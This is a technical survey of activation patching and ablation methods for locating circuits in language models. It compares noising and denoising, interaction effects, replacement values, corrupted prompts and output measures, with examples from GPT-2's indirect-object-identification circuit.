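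The copying can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a run on the clean prompt to measure how much of the behaviour disappears. Denoising puts a clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt to measure how much of the behaviour returns. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a typical denoising experiment. The clean prompt was English text ending in a trigger sequence that makes the model continue in French. For the corrupted run, the researchers replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise, which returned the model to English. They then restored one component's clean activation and took any shift towards French as that component's effect.

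Testing one component in both directions takes four runs, each with its own output $Y$, usually a logit difference:

| | Component has its clean activation | Component has its corrupted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs on the clean prompt | $Y_{\text{clean}}$ | $Y_{\text{noised}}$ |
| Model runs on the corrupted prompt | $Y_{\text{denoised}}$ | $Y_{\text{corrupted}}$ |

Each direction compares the two outputs in one row:

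$$\text{noising effect} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}} \qquad\qquad \text{denoising effect} = Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Researchers, including Bayat Makou and colleagues, often treat noising as a test of a component's necessity and denoising as a test of its sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda say more carefully that noising shows whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour on the clean prompt, and denoising shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour on the corrupted prompt. Noising and denoising have equal effects only if the component makes the same difference whichever prompt the rest of the model is processing.

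### OR gates and AND gates

Heimersheim and Nanda show how far the two directions can diverge with a hypothetical circuit in which components A and B feed a third, C, and only C affects the output. Suppose A and B each have the value 1 when they carry the clean information and 0 when they don't. If C is an OR gate, it needs at least one of them. If C is an AND gate, it needs both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches only A:

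| Run | A | B | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A noised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Noising effect of A** | | | **0** | **1** | **1** |
| **Denoising effect of A** | | | **1** | **0** | **1** |

Noising either input of the OR gate, A or B, has no effect because the other still supplies the signal. A researcher who noises them one at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, whereas denoising gives each full credit. The errors are reversed for the AND gate, where noising either input breaks the behaviour but denoising one has no effect while the other is still corrupted. Only the ADDER gets the same score in both directions.

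Heimersheim and Nanda expect OR gates where a model has redundant components in parallel, such as backup heads, and AND gates where one step depends on another. Chen and colleagues point out that most circuit discovery methods rely on noising, so they tend to miss inputs to OR gates.

A successful denoising experiment doesn't show that earlier components were unnecessary, as a second hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda illustrates. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone fails because the word "Peace" is still missing, while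 restoring the neuron succeeds because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps.

Running both directions and keeping any component that scores in either one works for the gates in the table, but not for every arrangement. Suppose C needs at least two of three components. Noising one leaves two, so the behaviour survives, and denoising one supplies only one, so the behaviour doesn't return. All three components score zero in both directions, even though the behaviour depends entirely on them. Chen and colleagues' result that noising recovers AND gates and denoising recovers OR gates doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a single gate that feeds the output directly.

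### Redundant causes and broken chains

Philosophers have long debated cases of overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient on their own, as when both inputs to an OR gate are on. In one example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither rock broke the bottle. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has adopted this counterfactual idea of causation along with its known flaws.

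In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit if hers had missed. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and expects ordinary ablation to find the primary component but miss the backup. This holds only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss, because if it made up for all of it, ablating the primary component would have no effect. Preemption is still easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher who has found the primary component can ablate it and search again. In overdetermination, the causes act simultaneously, so testing components one at a time may find none of them.

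It is less clear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that parallel components usually add to each other's effects, which leaves each one detectable. A later experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues comes close to demonstrating it. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the answer should be a later year. Ablating MLP 1 (numbered from zero) lowered the model's score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. The two MLPs' functions overlap, but MLP 2 comes after MLP 1 and may be compensating for its loss, which would make this another case of preemption.

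One objection to Mueller's argument is that neural networks are continuous, so a redundant component should still have some effect. Mueller replies that the effect may be too small to notice. In an invented example, two neurons feed a unit that reaches 0.9 with one of them and 1.0 with both. Noising either neuron lowers the unit's value by only 0.1, while denoising either one raises it by 0.9. Researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, and a threshold of 0.2 would exclude both neurons from a circuit found by noising.

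Mueller's other concern is that counterfactual dependence isn't transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it. Likewise, a component can strongly affect a second component that strongly affects the answer, yet barely affect the answer, perhaps because it also triggers something that cancels the second component's contribution. Dependence is guaranteed to pass along the chain if the middle component lies on every path from the first component to the last and the first can set it to any value. Heads and neurons rarely lie on every path, because the residual stream carries information around them.

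Mueller illustrates the consequences with Pythia 70M, a small model that predicts "4" after a numbered list with items 1, 2 and 3. An earlier study had found a circuit for this in which a learned feature in layer 3 represented succession in general, but the circuit contained no inputs to that feature. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on this feature instead of on the answer. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in the earliest layer, which fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The original search had missed them because it kept only components with a large enough effect on the answer. Keeping every local dependence would soon make the graph too large to interpret. The new search also returned features for numbers in citations, which may reflect the texts Mueller used more than the behaviour itself.

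### The interaction effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the gap between noising and denoising is a known quantity in causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In their terms, denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE) and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE). The names are not standard, and the original definition of the natural indirect effect is what they call the PIE. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction effect, INT:

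$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

A noising score therefore equals PIE + INT. INT is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for the OR gate, $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$ for the AND gate, and $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$ for the ADDER. A negative INT means the component matters less when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, and a positive INT means it matters more.

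INT is also needed to account for the full difference in output between the two prompts. Changing the prompt affects the output through the component and through everything that bypasses it. In the OR gate, each route alone produces the whole effect of 1, so their sum is 2, and INT removes the double count. In the AND gate, neither route alone has any effect, so INT is the entire effect.

For a transformer, the bypass of a head consists of the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in its bypass, and $\Psi$ the function that the later layers compute from the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

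$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

where $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature. If $\Psi$ is a straight-line function, adding a vector to the stream always has the same effect, and INT is zero.

A one-dimensional example shows how curvature produces interaction. Suppose the later layers square their input, the corrupted stream is 0, the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. The output is 9 for the clean run, 4 for the noised run, 1 for the denoised run and 0 for the corrupted run. The component scores 5 by noising (9 − 4) and 1 by denoising (1 − 0). The difference of 4 equals the second derivative (2) times the two changes (1 and 2). Real transformers behave similarly. When the researchers gradually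 moved the outputs of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

### How far the two measures disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every head in several models in both directions and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | What changes in the corrupted prompt | Correlation in GPT-2 small |
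|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Later year | The starting year becomes one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | All names change and none repeats | 0.509 |

The correlation for a gender-bias task falls in between, at 0.603. It can be much lower in larger models, dropping to 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL, where a head's rank by noising barely predicts its rank by denoising.

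In both low-scoring tasks, the corrupted prompt removes most of the problem. Without a repeated name, the IOI circuit has nothing to detect, and in the year task almost any ending comes after 01. In the two high-scoring tasks, the model still has to solve the same problem with a different answer. The researchers attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are, but similar wording can't be the whole explanation, since the year task changes only two digits and still scores low.

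The effect on individual IOI heads is large. The values are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs in GPT-2 small, with all the names changed in the corrupted prompts. Ranks are out of 144 heads, and small discrepancies in the sums are due to rounding.

| Head | Class | Denoising (PIE) | INT | Noising (NIE) | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.58 | −2.28 | +0.29 | 1 | 12 |
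| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.48 | −0.37 | +0.11 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | +0.08 | −0.10 | −0.02 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | +1.24 | +1.21 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 | +1.06 | +1.08 | 19 | 2 |

Head 9.6 is one of the three Name Movers, but noising makes it look harmful because the model does better on average when the head's output is corrupted. Wang and colleagues found the head by path patching, which kept the other heads at their original outputs. Ordinary noising also changes the outputs of later heads, and those changes can outweigh the head's own contribution.

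The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers rank 4–12 by denoising but 15–128 by noising. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found a related distortion between the two classes of head in *Slaying the Hydra*. In their noising experiment, the backups scored 0.74 and the Name Movers 0.14, but the order reversed when the researchers held selected later components at their clean values.

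Denoising misses a different part of the circuit. Noising ranks all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them, head 5.5, that high. S-Inhibition head 8.6 ranks first by noising but close to last by denoising. This happens because the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". A restored S-Inhibition signal can direct the Name Movers away from the repeated name, but there is no "Mary" for them to copy. Restoring a Name Mover works better because its output already includes the name.

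A further test in "The Curse of Multiple Mediators" shows that a negative INT doesn't reliably identify backup heads. INT is negative for the four that resemble Name Movers. If these four back up the Name Movers, ablating the three Name Movers should increase their effect. For three of the four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), it made almost no difference. Head 10.2, with an INT of only −0.07, did behave like a backup, and its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. INT summarizes a head's interaction with the rest of the model, so it can't show which other heads are involved. The averages also hide a lot of variation. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across prompt pairs was larger than the score's absolute mean.

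### Why individual scores don't add up

Most studies use individual scores to choose a group of components, which they then ablate together. A group's effect need not be the sum of its members' effects. For two components or groups A and B,

$$\text{effect}(A \text{ and } B) = \text{effect}(A) + \text{effect}(B) + \text{cross-interaction}(A, B)$$

where each effect comes from noising. For the OR gate this gives $1 = 0 + 0 + 1$, and for the AND gate $1 = 1 + 1 - 1$. The signs are the opposite of those for INT, which makes it easy to misread one as the other. With more components, every pair, triple and larger subset contributes a term of its own.

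In "The Curse of Multiple Mediators", Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated groups of heads in GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with those from the corrupted prompt. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The smaller ablation lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual pairs can't explain the result.

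The other 118 heads have opposite effects depending on whether the circuit is intact. When it is intact, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. When the circuit has already been removed, ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the circuit and these heads is −2.52. No single number can therefore describe how much the 118 heads contribute to IOI.

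### What single-site patching cannot distinguish

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, approach the same problem by asking which combinations of internal states an experiment produces. Suppose head A feeds head B, and their outputs are summarized by two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which equal $a_0$ and $b_0$ on the clean prompt. If a researcher patches A, the model recomputes B, and in the simplest case $a$ and $b$ move along a straight line, $b = ma + c$. If the researcher patches B, $a$ stays at $a_0$ while $b$ varies. Patching one site at a time therefore reaches only two lines in the plane of possible states.

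Any explanation that differs from the true one only away from those lines will fit the data equally well. An example is a difference proportional to

$$g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

Suppose components A and B have clean values $a_0 = b_0 = 1$, and B normally copies A, so that $b = a$. The output could be $a + b$, or it could be $a + b + 3(a-1)(b-a)$. In the second formula, the factor $a-1$ is zero whenever A is clean, and $b-a$ is zero whenever B has recomputed normally. If the researcher patches A to 0, B also becomes 0 and both formulas give 0. If the researcher patches B to 0, A stays at 1 and both formulas give 1. To tell the formulas apart, the researcher has to change A while holding B fixed. At $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, for example, the first gives 1 and the second gives −2.

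The problem grows with the number of components. Suppose the possible explanations are polynomials of degree $d$ in the outputs of $k$ sites, and all connections are straight lines. Such a polynomial has $\binom{d+k}{k}$ coefficients, but patching one site at a time fixes only $1 + kd$ combinations of them. For cubic polynomials, this leaves 3 of 10 dimensions (30%) undetermined with two sites, and 40 of 56 (71.4%) with five.

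These percentages apply to idealized connections. If the connection passes through a normalization step, the undetectable terms start at degree five, and if it passes through a softmax, no term of finite degree is undetectable. In 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single-site patching could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic hypotheses that Kadu and colleagues considered, but often only weakly. In 171 of the runs, patching both sites together put two hypotheses that differed by $g$ more than ten times as far apart, in mean square, as single-site patching did. Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after collecting the data, and it measures how visible an interaction would be, not whether the models contain one.

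### Testing whether an effect carries over

Kadu and colleagues also propose a direct test that requires no assumptions about polynomials. Let $Y(a, b)$ now be the model's output when the researcher sets the complete outputs of A and B to $a$ and $b$. The four-point transport contrast is

$$T(a, b) = \big[Y(a, b) - Y(a, b_0)\big] - \big[Y(a_0, b) - Y(a_0, b_0)\big]$$

The second bracket is B's ordinary patching effect, measured while A is clean. The first is the same effect measured after A has changed. If $T$ is zero, B's effect is the same in both cases. In the invented example, with both outputs set to 0, $T$ is 0 under the first hypothesis and 3 under the second. The formula has the same structure as INT, but only one named component changes instead of the whole rest of the model. Computing $T$ requires two runs that single-site patching usually doesn't provide. Both change A, one with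 B held at its clean output and the other with B set to its new value.

They applied the test to the IOI circuit, with the four S-Inhibition heads as A and the three Name Movers as B. The test covered 31 usable combinations of head pair and prompt, with 256 joint states for each. In the median case, the root mean square of $T$ was 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. Individual states could deviate more, and the largest deviation within a combination had a median of 17.4%. Researchers who reused the Name Mover's ordinary score after changing an S-Inhibition head would usually have been close to right.

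Head 9.9 nevertheless had an INT of −2.28 in the earlier experiment. The two results are compatible because INT compares the head's effect on two prompts with different names, while $T$ keeps the clean prompt and changes one earlier head. The transport test also forces the Name Mover's output to a chosen value. S-Inhibition heads act by changing where the Name Movers attend, and therefore what they write, so forcing the output excludes this route. The test shows that the two heads' effects are nearly additive once both outputs are fixed.

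A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. For every template, the median deviation was below both limits, which were 0.10 logits and 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. In the first experiment, the full range was about 6.5 times the typical effect, so the second limit would allow a deviation of about 6.5% of the typical effect.

The planned comparison with control heads did not resolve whether the S-Inhibition heads interact with the Name Movers more than unrelated heads do. Kadu and colleagues paired the same Name Movers with four early heads that have no known role in IOI. Only 111 of these 268 contrasts exceeded the required margin of ten times the numerical noise, and the rest were too small to distinguish reliably from rounding errors. The plan required every criterion to succeed, so the researchers still call the overall result exploratory.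 Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the controls were in layers 0–3 and the S-Inhibition heads were in layers 7 and 8.

A model fitted to ordinary patching data can't replace the missing runs. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial to the single-site results and used it to predict $T$, with a median error of 7.45 logits. Assuming that $T$ was zero gave an error of 0.010.

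### When a single-component score can be trusted

The formula for INT implies that noising and denoising agree if either the clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations or the layers after the component are close to linear over the range that the patch covers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the first condition to explain why an early study of gender bias, which only changed "she" to "he", found nearly equal scores in both directions.

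Their IOI results are consistent with the second. The circuit's three heads in the final layer have INT values between 0.002 and 0.021, even though two of them have sizeable effects on the answer. Only one MLP and the final normalization lie between these heads and the logits. The Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9, two layers earlier, have the largest negative INT values. Three heads are too few to establish a rule, but scores for components near the output should generally be safer to rely on.

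Researchers can measure INT instead of assuming that the conditions hold. The same clean and corrupted runs can be reused for every component, so this takes two patched runs per component instead of one. If INT is small compared with the score, the direction of patching makes little difference for that component on those prompts.

But agreement between the two directions doesn't show that a search has found every relevant component. Swapping the names in the IOI prompts brings the rankings close together but hides part of the circuit. With those prompts, noising leaves all four Induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has unrelated names. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so patching barely changes the output of heads that only detect the repetition. The gate that needs two of three inputs is a more extreme case, since the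 PIE, NIE and INT of each input are exactly zero. A large score in either direction is good evidence that a component affects the answer on the prompts tested, but low scores in both could still come from redundancy that appears only when patching several components together.

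## Replacement values, prompts and output measures

The result of a patching or ablation experiment also depends on what value the researcher substitutes for a component's, which prompts they compare, and how they measure the change in the output. Each choice can make an important component look unimportant, or an unimportant one look important.

### Four replacement values

Later layers always read a vector from the residual stream, so a researcher who removes a component must choose a value to replace its activation. Let $A(x)$ be the component's activation on prompt $x$, $M(x)$ the model's prediction, and $M(x; a)$ its prediction when the researcher sets the activation to $a$.

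| Method | Value of $a$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[A(x')]$ | What happens if it adds its average output on every prompt? |
| Resample ablation | $A(x')$ for a random prompt $x'$ | What happens if it responds to a different prompt? |
| Optimal ablation | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x\, L(M(x; a), M(x))$ | How well can the model do without information from the component? |

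The noising experiments in the previous section were a form of resample ablation in which the researcher picks $x'$ by hand. In the last row, $L$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's. It is usually the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different.

Three invented components show how much the choice of replacement value can matter. The first writes 10 on every prompt, and a later neuron stops working if it receives less than 5. The second writes 1 or −1, but later layers use only the absolute value. The third writes 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John". Both answers are equally common, and nothing else in the model distinguishes them.

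| Component | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | Later neuron stops | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| 1 or −1, sign ignored | Later layers receive 0, which they have never seen | Same as zero | No effect | No effect |
| 1 for "Mary", −1 for "John" | Model guesses 50–50 | Model guesses 50–50 | Model is confidently wrong half the time | Model guesses 50–50 |

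The first two components carry no information about the prompt that the model uses. Zero ablation still makes both look important, and mean ablation makes the second look important. Resampling correctly shows both as unimportant but exaggerates the importance of the third. The KL divergence is 0.69 for a 50–50 guess and infinite for a wrong answer given with complete confidence.

The third case follows an example from Li and Janson (2024). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* introduced optimal ablation and divides the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the damage that the replacement value itself causes, either because it makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or because it conflicts with the outputs of other components, which can make later activations incoherent. Layer normalization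 can add to this damage, since removing a component with a large constant output rescales the outputs of all the others.

Researchers who want to know what a component contributes usually want to measure the effect of deletion alone. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt does less damage on average than the constant $a^*$. Resampling draws a constant at random each time, and since no single constant does less average damage than $a^*$, no mixture of constants can either. Any damage beyond that of $a^*$ must therefore come from spoofing. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which finds a good constant but not necessarily the best one.

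The comparison of methods covered all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. For noising, the names were replaced with unrelated ones.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Noising | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage (KL divergence) | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal damage as a share of this method's, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
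| Rank correlation with noising | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. Zero ablation also differs most from the other methods in how it ranks components, which matters more for locating a function. Noising may do far more damage than optimal ablation for a few components, which would explain why the two figures for noising look inconsistent.

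Optimal ablation gives a score of zero to the component that always writes 10, although deleting that component would break the model. The zero correctly indicates that the component carries no information about the prompt, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model can do without the component's output. The replacement value $a^*$ may also be one that the component never produces.

The choice of replacement value doesn't always change the conclusion. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, compared with about 6% for five random heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) also reports that its conclusions from zero ablation hold under mean ablation. But *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*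 (2026) found that the scores of selected heads varied more under zero ablation. Disagreement between two methods about a component suggests that at least one of them is measuring something besides lost information.

### Damage from the size of the change

Even a sensible replacement changes the residual stream, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any change of that size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) proposes a control for this. Mean ablation adds the vector $\Delta = \bar x - x$ to the stream, where $x$ is the block's output and $\bar x$ is its mean. The control instead adds the entries of $\Delta$ in a shuffled order. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but it is unrelated to what the block computed.

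In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with state-space layers, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the control with shuffled vectors lowered it by nearly the same amount. The average difference between the two lay between −0.044 and +0.016 points. In two image classifiers that use only attention, ablation lowered accuracy more than the control did, by up to 4.2 points in one and 1.0 in the other, so the comparison can detect lost content when enough is lost.

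Ablation removes a MambaVision block's output, while the control only adds noise to it. When the two do equal damage, the amount of damage isn't evidence of the output's content. The block may still compute something useful, because the two could do equal harm for different reasons. The same proportions may not hold in language models.

### Activations the model never produces

Patching in a real activation from another prompt avoids some of these problems, since the component has produced that value before. But the rest of the model is still processing the original prompt, and the combination may never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a model's activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, including the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Copying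 the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ produces $(r, r)$, which lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and is therefore outside the disc of natural activations.

Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention and found such departures in all of them. Many are harmless because the activation has moved in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that the model never uses on ordinary text. If such a pathway happens to produce the expected answer, the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

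*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found that the distance between a patched activation and natural ones was a poor guide to these cases. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they left normal behaviour unchanged, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at detecting those interventions, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. The interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the rest.

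In a better test, Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into the range they occupy on natural prompts and measured how much of the decision survived. The test scored at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. In the three larger models, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

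The problem may be rare in ordinary experiments. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In the main exception, Liu and Chen trained an intervention on Qwen2.5-7B to change the verb after a singular or plural subject, while barring it from the directions that carry the real signal. About 30% of its successes relied on unusual activity. An optimizer searches for anything that works, so it is more likely to find an unnatural route than a researcher who copies over a whole activation. The test is also poor at detecting pathways made of individually normal neurons, so the low figure for GPT-2 and Pythia doesn't rule them out.

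### What the corrupted prompt leaves unchanged

As with the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, patching can't detect a component whose activation is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts, even if the model depends on it heavily. There are several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt, and each misses something different. The table uses the kinds of change that Heimersheim and Nanda list, for a clean prompt with the names "Mary and John … John".

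| Names in corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, and whether it came first or second | One name occurs twice |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer | One name occurs twice, and the answer came first |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether a name occurs twice | The first two names |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names, and whether one occurs twice | The next word should be a name |

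The S-Inhibition heads carry two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position, and the position signal is stronger. In the second row, the repeated name changes from "John" to "Mary" but still comes second in the opening clause, so the position signal is the same in both runs. Patching these heads would reveal only the identity signal, and a head that carried only position would look irrelevant to IOI.

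This is useful for studying the identity signal by itself, but it is a mistake to read the resulting list of heads as the whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with prompts that differ in few respects, to help establish what each component tracks, and then confirming the circuit on prompts that vary everything it is supposed to handle.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) show in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that different corrupted prompts can produce very different lists of heads. They used denoising on GPT-2 small and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted IOI prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", they detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three Name Movers using the logit difference. When they kept the second "John" and replaced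 the first two names with unrelated ones, they detected all three Name Movers and both Negative Name Movers, but no S-Inhibition heads.

Both lists are correct but incomplete. The second corruption removes "Mary" from the prompt, so restoring an S-Inhibition head can't bring the name back. A researcher who ran only one of the experiments would have missed most or all of a class of heads that the IOI circuit depends on.

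### Gaussian noise and replaced words

Writing matched prompts takes effort, and some tasks have no natural counterpart. An easier method, Gaussian noise corruption, adds random numbers to the embeddings of the important words. Zhang and Nanda used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, as in an earlier study of how models recall facts. They compared this with replacing the words, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in".

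For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the two methods gave different results about where the model retrieves the fact. Restoring groups of neighbouring MLP layers produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely visible one with replaced words. The noise peak was two to five times higher across the group sizes tested.

The results for the later-year task in GPT-2 small differed even more. With logit difference as the measure, word replacement identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4. The first four also belong to circuits that earlier studies had found with more elaborate methods. Noise also identified 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4, but it missed 6.9 and 8.11 and added 0.9, 8.10 and three heads that seemed to work against the right answer.

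Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause inside the model and found signs that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. On clean IOI prompts, the Name Movers give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the corrupted prompt swaps in the other name, they attend just as strongly to the new answer. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered only about half of the clean logit difference with noise, but all of it with replaced words. Noise also gave the measured effect of head 0.10 the wrong sign. This Duplicate Token head supports the right answer in the intact model, but with noise it reads the noisy embedding directly and largely stops attending to the first "John".

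These findings favour word replacement, but some results from noise are still correct. All the heads that noise detected for IOI belong to the circuit. On addition and subtraction in the larger model GPT-J, word replacement gave the sharper peaks, by up to a factor of four, so noise doesn't always exaggerate. Results also depend on the strength of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can often still recover the answer when the noise is slightly weaker.

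When no suitable replacement words exist, optimal ablation can remove the subject instead. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with a trained constant and repeated the factual recall experiment. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest figure with noise was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15–23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant gives a more sharply defined location, but that alone doesn't show that the location is right, and the correct location for factual recall isn't known.

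### How to measure the change

Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, and restoring a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary". The apparent size of this effect depends on the measure and on the logits before the head was restored.

| Logit difference | Accuracy | Probability of "Mary" | Log probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 → −4 | Wrong → wrong | 0.2% → 1.8% | −6.00 → −4.02 |
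| −1 → 1 | Wrong → right | 27% → 73% | −1.31 → −0.31 |
| 4 → 6 | Right → right | 98.2% → 99.8% | −0.018 → −0.002 |

The head does the same thing in every row, but only the logit difference gives it the same score each time. Accuracy changes only when the head changes whether the model's answer is correct. If ten heads each contribute a little, accuracy may show no effect for nine of them and the whole effect for the tenth. Probability exaggerates effects near 50% and shrinks them elsewhere. Log probability works well for unlikely answers, but it can barely rise once the model is confident.

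Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream. It also stays the same when a component raises the logits of both names equally. A head that helps the model produce a name, but not choose between the two, therefore scores zero by logit difference, although it can raise the probability of "Mary" if words other than the two names also have appreciable probability.

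Heads that work against the correct answer are especially easy to miss when the output measure is probability. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with the second name replaced, the corrupted model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head could not lower it by more than 0.03. The average effect across heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, which put the threshold for detecting a harmful head at −0.027. Negative Name Mover 11.10 scored −0.022 and was not detected. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and probability detected neither Negative Name Mover. The logit difference detected both heads in both experiments, since logits can keep falling when the probability is already near zero.

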